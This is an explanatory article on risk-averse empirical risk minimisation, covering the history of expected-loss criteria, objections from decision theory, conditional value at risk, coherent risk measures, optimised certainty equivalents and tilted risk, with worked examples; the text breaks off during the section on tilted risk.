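# Risk-Averse Empirical Risk Minimisation: Training on Risk Measures of the Loss Instead of Its Average

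## Why supervised learning minimises an average, and what the average leaves out

Supervised learning trains a program to predict answers from labelled examples, such as scans paired with diagnoses or house descriptions paired with prices. Training usually means searching for the model with the smallest average error on those examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Risk-averse ERM also searches for a model using those examples, but replaces the average with a summary that gives large errors more weight. This is useful when the worst errors matter most, because two models with the same average error can have very different worst errors.

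### The parts of a learning problem

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters θ. It turns an input x into a prediction:

ŷ = h(x; θ)

A loss scores one prediction against the right answer y, and a larger score is worse:

L = ℓ(ŷ, y)

Squared error, (y − ŷ)², is a common loss for numerical answers. Classifiers that output probabilities usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class. The loss is about 0.05 when that probability is 0.95 and about 3.0 when it is 0.05.

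The data distribution P is the unknown process that produces pairs of inputs and answers, (x, y) ~ P. Since the pair is random, the loss is random too. How often a model incurs each size of loss is its loss distribution, and the mean of that distribution is the expected loss:

E[L] = the mean of ℓ(h(x; θ), y) over (x, y) ~ P

Nobody can compute this without knowing P. What people do have is a training sample of n independent draws from it:

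S = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}

ERM uses the sample as a stand-in for the distribution and selects the parameters with the lowest average loss on it:

θ̂ = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

For a neural network there is no formula for the minimum, so training approaches it in small moves. The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast the average loss would rise as each parameter increased. A gradient step shifts every parameter a little in the opposite direction, with a small number γ setting the size of the move:

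θ ← θ − γ ∇(1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢ

With millions of examples, a single such step would take a pass through all of them. Practitioners therefore draw a small random set of m examples for each step, a minibatch, and use the average gradient over that set alone:

g = (1/m) Σ ∇Lᵢ, summed over the examples i in the minibatch

### Two models with the same average

Suppose we evaluate two models on the same ten examples. Model A has a loss of 1.0 on every example, while Model B has a loss of 0.5 on nine of them and 5.5 on the tenth.

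| Model | Losses on the ten examples | Total | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, ten times | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5, nine times; 5.5, once | 10.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

These two models tie under ERM. Whether they should tie depends on what the loss measures. If it is the minutes a clerk spends correcting a badly sorted letter, the clerk loses ten minutes either way, and the average leaves out nothing important. If it is harm to ten patients, model B leaves nine of them slightly better off than model A would and one far worse off.

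Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, a survey of alternatives to the average, list several situations where a model with a small average loss can still give bad results. A classifier can do well on average while failing on a rare class, or on a group of people with few examples in the data. The data can change after training, and a rare catastrophe barely changes the mean. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) observe in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* that the mean is still the usual measure for models in safety-critical fields such as medicine.

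The name "risk-averse empirical risk minimisation" uses "risk" in two senses. In "empirical risk minimisation" it has its learning-theory sense, where a model's risk is its expected loss and its empirical risk is its average loss on the sample. In "risk-averse" it means exposure to bad outcomes, as it does in finance and ordinary speech. Models A and B have equal risk in the first sense and very unequal risk in the second. To avoid the confusion, *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning* (2020) uses "expected loss" and "empirical loss" instead of "risk" and "empirical risk". It classes both as risk-neutral because they put the same weight on every example, whatever its loss.

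### How the expected loss became the default

Averaging over uncertain outcomes is much older than machine learning. Mathematicians of the early eighteenth century valued a gamble at its expectation, which is its probability-weighted average payoff. In a letter of 1713, Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game for which this gives an absurd answer, the St Petersburg paradox. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and receives 2ᵏ ducats if that happens on toss k. Each possible k adds (1/2ᵏ) × 2ᵏ = 1 ducat to the expectation, so the expectation is infinite, yet it seems irrational to pay a large sum to play. Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the logarithm of the payoff instead. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this practice of maximising expected utility a basis in axioms.

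Abraham Wald carried the idea into statistics. According to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, his 1939 paper treated hypothesis testing and estimation as special cases of one decision problem and defined loss and risk functions for it. Wald (1950) set out the full scheme in *Statistical Decision Functions*. A "weight function" gives the loss from each wrong decision, and the risk is the expected loss plus the expected cost of gathering the data. Wald judged decision rules by their risk alone, with the brief justification that doing so "seems reasonable".

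Vladimir Vapnik made the same structure the foundation of learning theory. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) describes a general setting in which the learner has a set of functions and an independent sample from an unknown distribution, and aims to minimise the expected loss. The setting allows any loss. Squared error gives least squares, and the negative logarithm of a density gives maximum likelihood.

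Research then turned to the gap between the sample average and the expected loss. Vapnik explains in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* that ERM finds models that approach the best in the set exactly when sample averages converge to expected losses uniformly over the set of functions. The same paper reports a neural network for reading handwritten digits from US mail that made 5.1% errors after plain ERM. Methods that also limited the model's flexibility, or fitted it separately around each input, still minimised some average of the loss but reduced the error rate to 3.3%, against roughly 2.5% for people.

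Much of the early theory concerned counts of classification errors, where the loss is always 0 or 1. As Holland and Tanabe note, the mean of such a loss determines its whole distribution. For losses that take many values, the mean is one property of the distribution among many, and Holland and Tanabe see no reason beyond technical convenience and historical precedent to restrict learning to it.

### Risk functionals and linearity

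A risk functional R is a rule that turns a loss distribution into one number to be minimised. The mean, the median and the largest loss are all risk functionals. The largest loss is often too strict to be useful. For example, if the task is to predict a normally distributed quantity under squared error, every prediction has an infinite worst-case loss, so the criterion cannot rank them. Most functionals proposed for risk-averse learning fall between the mean and the largest loss.

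Mathematically, the line that matters most runs between functionals that are linear in the distribution and those that are not. R is linear if, for any two loss distributions F and G and any proportion p,

R(pF + (1 − p)G) = p R(F) + (1 − p) R(G)

The mixture pF + (1 − p)G is the loss distribution that results when a random fraction p of the examples get their losses from F and the rest from G. Suppose a fair coin sends each example to model A or model B. The loss is then 1.0 in 50% of cases, 0.5 in 45% and 5.5 in 5%. The mean is 0.5 + 0.225 + 0.275 = 1.0, which is midway between the two models' means because the mean is linear. The largest loss is not linear, since the mixture's largest loss is 5.5, the same as for model B alone and well above the midpoint of the two models' largest losses.

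Applying a fixed function f to the loss before averaging gives R(L) = E[f(L)], which is linear in the distribution of the loss even when f is nonlinear. With f(L) = L², model A scores 1.0 and model B scores (9 × 0.25 + 30.25)/10 = 3.25, so A is now clearly better. The coin-flip mixture scores 2.125, exactly halfway between the two, as linearity requires.

Conversely, every linear R is the average of a transformed loss, at least when the loss takes finitely many values. Define f(c) as the value of R for a model whose loss is always c. A loss distribution with finitely many values c₁, c₂, … is a mixture of these constant losses with proportions p₁, p₂, …, so applying linearity repeatedly gives R(L) = Σ pₖ f(cₖ) = E[f(L)].

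For a model fixed in advance, the average of f(L) over a random sample is an unbiased estimate of its expected value, which means that it is correct on average over repeated samples, however small they are. Likewise, the average gradient on a random minibatch is an unbiased estimate of the gradient on the full training set, so training can take many noisy steps that each need little computation and go in the right direction on average. Each example's term in the sum also doesn't depend on the losses on the other examples, so a computer can process the examples independently and add up the results.

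A nonlinear functional generally lacks these properties. When R is the largest loss, single-example minibatches from model B give an average estimate of 1.0, but the true value over the ten examples is 5.5. Minibatch gradients can be wrong for the same reason.

### The case for keeping the mean

A defender of expected loss could reply to the tie between models A and B that if a single loss of 5.5 is too bad for nine small improvements to make up for, the loss is on the wrong scale. We should then correct the scale and keep averaging. This correction would naturally go in Wald's weight function. Squared error is already an example, since squaring the absolute error makes large errors count disproportionately more.

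Daniel Bernoulli applied the same idea to money, arguing that an extra ducat is worth less to someone the richer they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* entry on expected utility gives his example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, which is worth buying for 9,000 ducats for a rich man but not for a pauper. Bernoulli still takes an average, so the caution comes entirely from the curve of the utility function. Vapnik's general setting allows any loss, so the theory and software of ERM still apply after replacing L with f(L), although bounds that assume a limited range of losses will loosen if f widens that range.

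The defender can also appeal to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022). Anyone whose preferences among gambles are complete, transitive, continuous and independent ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. The condition that matters here is independence. For models, it means that a person who prefers A to B should still prefer A to B when either would handle only a share of the cases and the same third model would handle the rest. Independence constrains only the ranking, so R itself may still be nonlinear in the loss distribution. For instance, the logarithm of E[L²] is nonlinear in the distribution but ranks models exactly as E[L²] does.

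Critics reply that sensible people violate independence. In the economist Maurice Allais's example, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most of them also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. The first preference implies 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁, and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function allows both.

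Matthew Rabin's objection about scale applies quite directly to losses. Someone who maximises expected utility and, at every level of wealth, turns down an even gamble between losing $100 and gaining $110 must also turn down an even gamble between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum. A curve that bends enough to matter for small stakes becomes extreme for large ones. With f(L) = eᴸ, one example with a loss of 20 weighs as much as roughly 180 million examples with a loss of 1.

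The philosopher Lara Buchak and others argue that the trouble comes from equating caution with a curved utility function. Someone who can drink only one cup of coffee will choose one cup over a coin flip between none and two. Someone who would enjoy the second cup as much as the first, but wants a guaranteed minimum, may make the same choice. Expected utility theory has to describe both people with the same curved utility function.

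Defenders of the axioms have answers to some of these objections. They can describe outcomes more finely, so that getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million counts as nothing plus regret. But if outcomes can be described that flexibly, there may be no choices that violate the axioms. Defenders can also point out that people who give up independence can end up making plans they later want to abandon, or refusing free information. Decision theorists still disagree about this.

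If a misdiagnosis harms a patient equally whatever errors the model makes on other patients, averaging some function f(L) of the loss L can express that harm. But suppose a hospital must answer for its worst tenth of cases. The weight on a loss of 2.0 then depends on whether it falls in the worst tenth, which depends on all the other losses, so no f fixed in advance can reproduce that weight. Conditional value at risk, the average of the worst fraction of losses, weights each loss in this way. Löhr and colleagues show that it splits into a separate problem for each example only once the threshold η, above which losses count, is fixed.

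Changing the loss can also make the predicted probabilities less accurate. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Löhr and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this property fails for max(L − η, 0), the transformed loss that counts only the excess over the threshold η. In their example, the true probabilities of two classes are 0.8 and 0.2, and η is 0.5. Predicting the true probabilities gives an expected excess of about 0.22, while predicting 0.61 and 0.39 lowers it to about 0.09. A doctor who read the 0.61 as a frequency would be off by nineteen percentage points. The same problem arises when minimising conditional value at risk, which contains this transformed loss.

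## Conditional value at risk and the axioms of risk, from 1952

Researchers in finance developed several alternatives to the average loss before these were used in machine learning. An investor chooses how to divide money among assets much as a learner chooses parameters, and the portfolio's loss over a month is a random variable L, negative if the portfolio gains. A criterion for comparing portfolios therefore also works for comparing models.

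### Variance and value at risk

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz, in *Portfolio Selection*, weighed the expected return of a portfolio against its variance, which is the mean squared distance of the loss from its own mean. In a common form of the problem, the investor sets a target R for the expected return and looks for the least variable portfolio that reaches it:

minimise Var(L) subject to E[L] ≤ −R

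The calculation needs only the mean return of each asset and the covariances between the returns. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) solves an example with three assets whose returns follow a normal distribution. For a target return of 1.1% a month, the portfolio with the lowest variance has 45% in the S&P 500, 12% in US government bonds and 43% in small companies.

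Variance counts a surprisingly small loss as heavily as a surprisingly large one. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2024), a survey of risk measures, gives an example of two losses with the same mean, −1/3, and the same variance. The first ranges from −1 to 1, with high values rare, and the second is its mirror image, ranging from −5/3 to 1/3, with low values rare. Only the first loss can exceed 1/3, yet any criterion built from the mean and the variance scores the two equally.

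Value at risk concerns the bad side alone. It is the threshold η that only a fraction α of losses exceed:

VaR(L) = the smallest η for which P(L > η) ≤ α

In the portfolio example, value at risk at α = 0.05 is 9.0%, so the investor should expect to lose more than 9.0% in about one month in twenty. By the turn of the century, regulators had written value at risk into the finance industry's rules.

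The weakness of value at risk is that it does not depend on how large the losses beyond the threshold are. As before, model A has a loss of 1.0 on all ten examples, and model B has 0.5 on nine and 5.5 on the tenth. At α = 0.2, value at risk is 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, so B looks better, and it would still look better if its one large loss were 5,500. Value at risk also ranks Royset's two losses in the wrong order. At the same α, it is 0.106 for the loss that can reach 1 and 0.122 for the loss that cannot exceed 1/3.

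Rockafellar and Uryasev found an extreme case in a portfolio of shares and options on two Japanese companies, using 1,000 simulated days. After they adjusted one holding, the portfolio gained at least a certain amount on 95% of days, so its value at risk at α = 0.05 was negative. On the other 5% of days, it lost nearly six times that amount on average.

### Four axioms for a measure of risk

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, approached the matter from the other end. They listed properties that any sensible measure should have, then checked existing measures against the list, including those in US securities rules. They called a measure with all four properties coherent. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credit their paper with starting the theory of monetary risk measures. In terms of losses,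 the axioms are:

| Axiom | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If L₁ ≤ L₂ in every outcome, then R(L₁) ≤ R(L₂) | A loss that is never larger cannot be riskier |
| Translation | R(L + c) = R(L) + c for any constant c | A certain extra cost of c adds exactly c |
| Positive homogeneity | R(λL) = λR(L) for any λ > 0 | A change of currency should not change the ranking |
| Subadditivity | R(L₁ + L₂) ≤ R(L₁) + R(L₂) | Holding two positions together should not create extra risk |

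The mean and the largest loss both satisfy all four axioms, so the axioms do not single out one good measure. They do rule out bad ones, such as variance, which fails several of them. A constant loss of c has variance zero instead of c, and doubling every loss multiplies the variance by four instead of two.

Adding the standard deviation to the mean fixes those two faults but still breaks monotonicity. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.0 on every example, and an improvement cuts the loss to zero on one example in ten. The mean falls to 0.9, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.3, so the sum rises from 1.0 to 1.2. We would reject the improved model under this criterion, even though it is never worse than the original and sometimes better.

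Value at risk satisfies the first three axioms but not subadditivity. In an example of Royset's, an investment loses 2 dollars with probability 0.1 and gains 1 dollar with probability 0.9, and a second, independent investment has the same odds. At α = 0.1, each has a value at risk of −1, because the probability of doing worse than gaining a dollar is only 0.1. Subadditivity then requires the value at risk of the pair to be at most −2. But the pair gains 2 dollars with probability 0.81, loses 1 dollar with probability 0.18 and loses 4 dollars with probability 0.01. The probability of doing worse than gaining 2 dollars is therefore 0.19, which exceeds 0.1, and the value at risk of the pair is +1.

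An investor who minimised value at risk would put a million dollars entirely into one of the two investments, although splitting the money cuts the chance of losing 2 million from 10% to 1%. In the talk *Coherent Measures of Risk*, which shares its title with the paper Heath co-wrote, Heath criticises value at risk for discouraging diversification in this way and for not letting a firm allocate risk limits among its activities. With a subadditive measure, a firm can give each department a limit and know that its total risk stays within the sum of those limits.

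### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of losses. An equivalent definition averages value at risk over every level u from 0 to α:

CVaR(L) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(L) du

Model A has a CVaR of 1.0 at every level. For model B at α = 0.2, the worst two of ten losses are 5.5 and 0.5, so CVaR is 3.0 and A is now clearly better. CVaR also reverses the ranking of Royset's mirror-image losses. At α = 0.2, the loss that can reach 1 has a CVaR of 0.404, against 0.230 for the other.

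When the loss has a smooth distribution, CVaR is the mean of the losses above the value at risk. On a finite sample, the worst fraction α can include only part of an example. The worst 15% of ten examples is one and a half examples, so for model B the average is (5.5 + 0.5 × 0.5)/1.5, or about 3.83. Two shortcuts avoid splitting an example but give different answers. Averaging only the losses strictly above the value at risk of 0.5 gives 5.5, and averaging all losses at or above it gives 1.0, the plain mean. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, show that neither shortcut gives a coherent risk measure for such distributions, but splitting the example at the threshold does.

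Other names for conditional value at risk include expected shortfall, average value at risk, tail value at risk and superquantile. Royset prefers "superquantile", which was coined to separate the idea from finance, and treats all the names as synonyms although their original definitions differ slightly.

The notation is even more confusing. Many sources, including Royset and the 2002 paper by Rockafellar and Uryasev, use α for the confidence level, which is one minus the tail fraction, so their α = 0.95 means the worst 5%. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's 1999 paper, the confidence level is β and α is the threshold. Model B scores 3.0 if α = 0.2 is the tail fraction, but 1.125 if it is the confidence level, because the average then covers the worst eight out of ten examples.

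### CVaR as a minimum over thresholds

The definition of CVaR is awkward to optimise, because the set of worst examples changes whenever the model changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way around this by introducing a threshold η as an extra variable:

F(η) = η + (1/α) E[(L − η)₊], where (L − η)₊ = max(L − η, 0)

CVaR(L) = the minimum of F(η) over all η

To see why, raise η by a tiny amount δ. The first term goes up by δ. In the second, the excess over the threshold shrinks by δ for every loss above η and stays at zero for every loss below, so the mean excess falls by δ × P(L > η). The slope of F is therefore

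F′(η) = 1 − P(L > η)/α

The slope is negative when more than a fraction α of losses lie above η and positive when fewer do, so the minimum is where exactly a fraction α lies above η, which is the value at risk. At that η, the mean excess is α times the average amount by which tail losses exceed η, so dividing by α and adding η gives the average tail loss.

On a finite sample F has corners, but the argument is the same. For model B at α = 0.2, the slope changes sign at η = 0.5, where F = 0.5 + (0.1 × 5.0)/0.2 = 3.0. At α = 0.1, exactly a tenth of losses lie above every η from 0.5 up to 5.5, so F equals 5.5 throughout that range.

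Because of that flat stretch, value at risk drops from 5.5 to 0.5 as α rises past 0.1, while CVaR only falls from 5.5 at α = 0.099 to 5.45 at α = 0.101. Value at risk is the point where F reaches its minimum, and CVaR is the minimum value. As Rockafellar and Uryasev explained in 2002, the minimum value generally responds far more smoothly to changes in a problem than the location of the minimum does.

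The formula also keeps convex problems convex. A function is convex if its value midway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so training cannot get stuck in a worse one. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the parameters θ for linear models such as linear and logistic regression.

If the loss on each example is convex in θ, so is CVaR. Subtracting η from the loss leaves it convex in θ and η together, and so does taking the larger of the result and zero. Averaging over examples and adding η also preserve convexity, so F is convex in the pair (θ, η). Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two settings, each paired with its own best threshold. At the midpoint of the two pairs, F is at most the average of the two CVaRs. Choosing the best threshold for the midpoint model cannot raise F, so that model's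 CVaR is also at most the average of the two.

Value at risk has no such guarantee. In the example of two investments, it rises and then falls as money moves from one to the other, and it is lowest when all the money is in one of them. CVaR at α = 0.1 reaches its minimum of 0.65 million dollars at an even split.

A neural network's loss is not convex in θ, and in general neither is its CVaR. The formula still holds, because minimising F over η for a fixed θ gives that model's exact CVaR whatever the shape of the loss. Training can therefore minimise one ordinary mean over θ and η together.

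When the loss is also linear in θ, as it is for portfolios, the sample version becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Rockafellar and Uryasev tested this on the three-asset example. For normal losses, value at risk and CVaR each equal the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, so minimising either one gives the same portfolio as minimising variance, as long as α is at most 0.5 and the return target binds.

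They drew random returns and minimised CVaR at α = 0.05 on the draws. With 1,000 ordinary random draws, the share in the S&P 500 was 54% instead of the correct 45%, yet the estimated CVaR was off by under 1%. With 20,000 draws spread more evenly over the distribution, the share was 45% and the estimated CVaR was within about 0.1% of the correct value. Very different portfolios had nearly the same CVaR, so estimating it accurately did not ensure an accurate choice of portfolio.

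The gain from convexity was clearer in the Japanese portfolio, whose losses were not normally distributed. Earlier work had hedged it by adjusting one holding at a time to minimise value at risk. Minimising CVaR one holding at a time gave similar hedges, the best of which reduced CVaR by 82%. Because their formula was convex, Rockafellar and Uryasev could also adjust four holdings at once, which reduced CVaR by 98%.

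### CVaR as a maximum over reweightings

In an ordinary average over n examples, each has weight 1/n. Suppose an opponent may change the weights to make the average loss as large as possible, but may not raise any weight above 1/α times its normal value. The largest average the opponent can reach is the CVaR:

CVaR(L) = the maximum of Σᵢ qᵢLᵢ, subject to 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1/(αn) and Σᵢ qᵢ = 1

The opponent does best by putting the maximum weight on the largest loss, then on the next largest, and so on until the weights add up to one. This takes αn examples, so the result is the average of the worst αn losses. For model B at α = 0.2, the maximum weight is 0.5. The loss of 5.5 gets weight 0.5, one of the losses of 0.5 gets the remaining weight, and the total is again 3.0.

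This form also follows from the formula with η. For any allowed weights and any threshold,

Σ qᵢLᵢ = η + Σ qᵢ(Lᵢ − η) ≤ η + Σ qᵢ(Lᵢ − η)₊ ≤ η + (1/(αn)) Σ (Lᵢ − η)₊

The equality holds because the weights sum to one. The first inequality replaces negative terms with zero, and the second replaces each weight with its cap. So for every η, F(η) is an upper bound on all reweighted averages. The opponent's best plan reaches this bound when η is the value at risk, since every loss above η then has the maximum weight and every loss below has none.

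This form makes coherence easy to check. For fixed weights, a weighted average never falls when losses rise, increases by c when every loss increases by c, and scales with the losses. Taking the maximum over weights preserves all three properties. Subadditivity holds because the maximum for L₁ + L₂ must use the same weights for both losses, while the separate maxima can use different weights. The maximum for the sum therefore cannot exceed the sum of the maxima.

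Royset describes two people who would always agree. One trusts the probabilities but is averse to risk, and compares decisions by CVaR. The other cares only about averages but suspects that the probabilities are wrong, and compares decisions by their worst average over distributions that multiply each probability by at most 1/α. A team that trains on CVaR because deployment data may differ from training data is therefore minimising the same quantity as a team that does so because large errors are especially harmful. The reweighting only changes how common the existing examples are, so it does not account for kinds of example that the training data lack.

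Artzner and colleagues showed that every coherent measure can be written this way, as the worst average loss over some set of probability distributions, and other sets give other criteria. As a reason to choose CVaR among them, Royset cites a theorem that it is the only family of measures satisfying a different set of four axioms: monotonicity, dependence on the loss distribution alone, a continuity condition, and a rule against giving a discount for combining positions that go wrong in the same event. This argument for CVaR depends on accepting the last rule, and someone who sees no harm in such a discount can still choose any other coherent measure.

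### Convex in the loss, concave in the distribution

There are two ways to combine models A and B half and half, and they have opposite effects on CVaR. One is to average their losses on each example, which gives nine examples a loss of (1.0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 and the tenth a loss of (1.0 + 5.5)/2 = 3.25. At α = 0.2 the CVaR is then (3.25 + 0.75)/2 = 2.0, midway between model A's 1.0 and model B's 3.0.

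The other is to mix their loss distributions by a coin flip, which gives a loss of 5.5 in 5% of cases, 1.0 in 50% and 0.5 in 45%. The worst 20% consists of all the cases at 5.5 and three-tenths of those at 1.0, so

CVaR = (0.05 × 5.5 + 0.15 × 1.0)/0.2 = 2.125

which is above the midpoint of 2.0.

CVaR is subadditive and positively homogeneous, so it is convex in the loss variable, and the CVaR of two models' averaged losses never exceeds the average of their CVaRs. The two are equal for A and B because A's loss is constant. They differ for B and a model C whose loss is 5.5 on a different example from B and 0.5 elsewhere. At α = 0.1 each model has a CVaR of 5.5, but averaging their losses gives 3.0 on two examples and 0.5 on the rest, so CVaR falls to 3.0. Tossing a coin between B and C leaves the loss at 5.5 in a tenth of cases, so CVaR stays at 5.5.

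CVaR is concave in the distribution, so an equal mixture of two distributions never has a CVaR below the midpoint of their CVaRs. This is because, in the formula with η, F(η) is the mean of a function of the loss for any fixed η, which makes it linear in the distribution. CVaR is the minimum of these linear functions, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. In the example, the best threshold is 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, but the mixture needs one threshold for both, and its best is 1.0. At that threshold, F is 1.0 for A and 3.25 for B, so the mixture's CVaR is their midpoint, 2.125.

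Some papers call CVaR convex without saying with respect to what. It is convex in the loss, which matters when optimising the parameters of a linear model. It is also concave in the distribution, which makes CVaR computed on a small sample too low on average.

### The average of the k largest losses

On a training sample, CVaR becomes something very simple. Choose α so that k = αn is a whole number, and sort the losses from largest to smallest. CVaR is the average of the first k:

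(1/k) × (sum of the k largest losses) = the minimum over η of η + (1/k) Σᵢ (Lᵢ − η)₊

Yanbo Fan and colleagues brought this criterion into supervised learning in 2017 under the name average top-k loss. Its two extremes are familiar. With k = n it is the average loss, so training on it is ERM. With k = 1 it is the largest loss. For the two models:

| k | α | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
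| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The models tie only at k = 10. For any smaller k, model A has the lower average, by a margin that shrinks as k grows and more of model B's small losses enter the average.

The number of training examples, n, limits how cautious the criterion can be. When α is 1/n or less, the worst fraction α falls within the single worst example, so the sample CVaR equals the largest loss. With 1,000 examples, α = 0.001 and α = 0.00001 give the same training objective, although they represent very different attitudes to risk. Even at α = 0.01, CVaR averages only ten losses, so a few unusual examples can change it substantially.

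## Utility-based and rank-based risk measures, from 1986

One can compute conditional value at risk (CVaR) on a sample by finding the best threshold η, or by sorting the losses and averaging the largest. Each method extends to a larger family of risk measures. Changing the penalty on losses above η gives the optimised certainty equivalents, which came from utility theory, while changing the weights on the sorted losses gives the distortion risks, which came from insurance and the psychology of choice.

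### Paying for part of a loss in advance

Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle introduced the optimised certainty equivalent (OCE) in 1986, for a person who divides an uncertain income between spending now and spending later. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that someone finds exactly as good or as bad as a gamble. Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, describe the version for losses. Someone facing an uncertain loss L pays an amount η in advance, then suffers a penalty φ on the part that the payment does not cover. The OCE is the lowest total cost they can reach by choosing η:

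R(L) = the minimum over η of η + E[φ(L − η)]

So η is the part of the loss that the decision maker accepts for certain. The penalty φ is convex, with φ(0) = 0 and φ(x) ≥ x for every x. Each unit of loss above η therefore adds at least one unit to the penalty, and each unit by which η exceeds the loss lowers the penalty by at most one. For a constant loss c, η = c is optimal, so the OCE is c. In a standard OCE, φ is also nondecreasing.

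Model B has a loss of 0.5 on nine examples and 5.5 on the tenth. Suppose each uncovered unit of loss costs 5 and overpayments are not refunded. Paying 0.5 in advance covers nine examples and leaves 5.0 uncovered on the tenth, which costs 25, so the average cost is 0.5 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.0. Paying 5.5 in advance covers every example but costs 5.5. The cheapest plan costs 3.0, which is model B's CVaR at α = 0.2 because the cost per uncovered unit, 5, equals 1/α.

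Other penalties give other familiar measures:

| Penalty φ(x) | Best η | R(L) |
|---|---|---|
| x | Any | E[L], the mean |
| max(x, 0)/α | Value at risk | CVaR at level α |
| x + κx² | The mean | E[L] + κVar(L), the mean-variance criterion |
| (exp(tx) − 1)/t | R(L) itself | (1/t) log E[exp(tL)], the tilted risk |

With φ(x) = x, η cancels and the total is the mean loss. With the quadratic penalty, the total is E[L] + κE[(L − η)²]. This is smallest when η is the mean, so the minimum is the mean plus κ times the variance. With the exponential penalty, the total's slope in η is 1 − exp(−tη) E[exp(tL)], which is zero at η = (1/t) log E[exp(tL)]. The expected penalty is zero there, so the minimum equals this η.

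*Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, which brought OCEs into the theory of supervised learning in 2020, rewrites them as the mean plus a charge for spread:

R(L) = E[L] + the minimum over η of E[φ(L − η) − (L − η)]

The second term is never negative. For CVaR at α = 0.2, it gives a weight of 4 to each unit by which a loss exceeds η and a weight of 1 to each unit by which a loss falls below η. With η = 0.5, it adds 0.1 × 4 × 5.0 = 2.0 to model B's mean of 1.0.

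### One average over the model and η together

Rockafellar and Uryasev's joint minimisation over the model's parameters θ and η works for every OCE, not only for CVaR:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ [η + φ(Lᵢ − η)] over θ and η

This is ordinary ERM with one extra parameter and the modified loss η + φ(L − η). The 2024 survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses the same step to turn problems with a risk-averse objective into equivalent problems with ordinary expectations.

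The best η also determines how much each example counts. Write φ′ for the slope of φ. Setting the slope of the total in η to zero gives

(1/n) Σᵢ φ′(Lᵢ − η) = 1

and the gradient in θ is (1/n) Σᵢ φ′(Lᵢ − η) ∇Lᵢ. So the numbers φ′(Lᵢ − η)/n are weights on the examples, and they add up to one. For CVaR they are 1/(αn) above the threshold and zero below it. An example's weight depends on how far its loss lies from η, and the other losses matter only through η.

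For the mean-variance criterion, the weight on example i is [1 + 2κ(Lᵢ − mean)]/n, which is negative when a loss is far enough below the mean. With κ = 2, each of model B's nine small losses has a weight of −0.1 and the large one has a weight of 1.9. The negative weights push a gradient step towards raising the nine small losses.

This happens because x + κx² decreases when x < −1/(2κ), so mean-variance is an OCE but not a standard one. Take two training examples with losses 1 and θ², and again let κ = 2. At θ = 0 the losses are 1 and 0, and the criterion is 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.0. At θ = 0.71 the losses are 1 and 0.5, and the criterion is 0.75 + 2 × 0.0625 = 0.875. The second model has a lower criterion even though it is worse on one example and no better on the other. The criterion has another minimum at θ = −0.71 and rises between the two, so it isn't convex in θ even though both losses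 are. A standard OCE avoids both problems. If every loss is convex in θ, its objective is convex in θ and η together.

### Tilted risk

The exponential penalty gives the tilted risk, which finance calls the entropic risk:

R_t(L) = (1/t) log E[exp(tL)]

The formula is older than the OCE. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) credits it to Howard and Matheson's 1972 work on risk-sensitive decisions. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) describes related uses of exponential weighting in statistics and in optimisation, where Kort and Bertsekas applied it in 1972 as a smooth approximation of a maximum.

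The parameter t sets the degree of risk aversion. For t near zero, the tilted risk is about E[L] + (t/2)Var(L), so it tends to the mean as t goes to zero. As t grows, the largest loss dominates the sum. A sum of n exponentials is at least the largest of them and at most n times the largest, so on a sample

largest loss − (log n)/t ≤ R_t(L) ≤ largest loss

For model B, the tilted risk is 1.13 at t = 0.1. At t = 1 it is log(0.9 × e^0.5 + 0.1 × e^5.5) = log 25.95, or about 3.26, and at t = 10 it is 5.27. Negative values of t give large losses less weight, and the tilted risk tends to the smallest loss as t goes to −∞.

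Differentiating the logarithm gives the weights on the examples:

∇R_t = Σᵢ wᵢ ∇Lᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(tLᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(tLⱼ)

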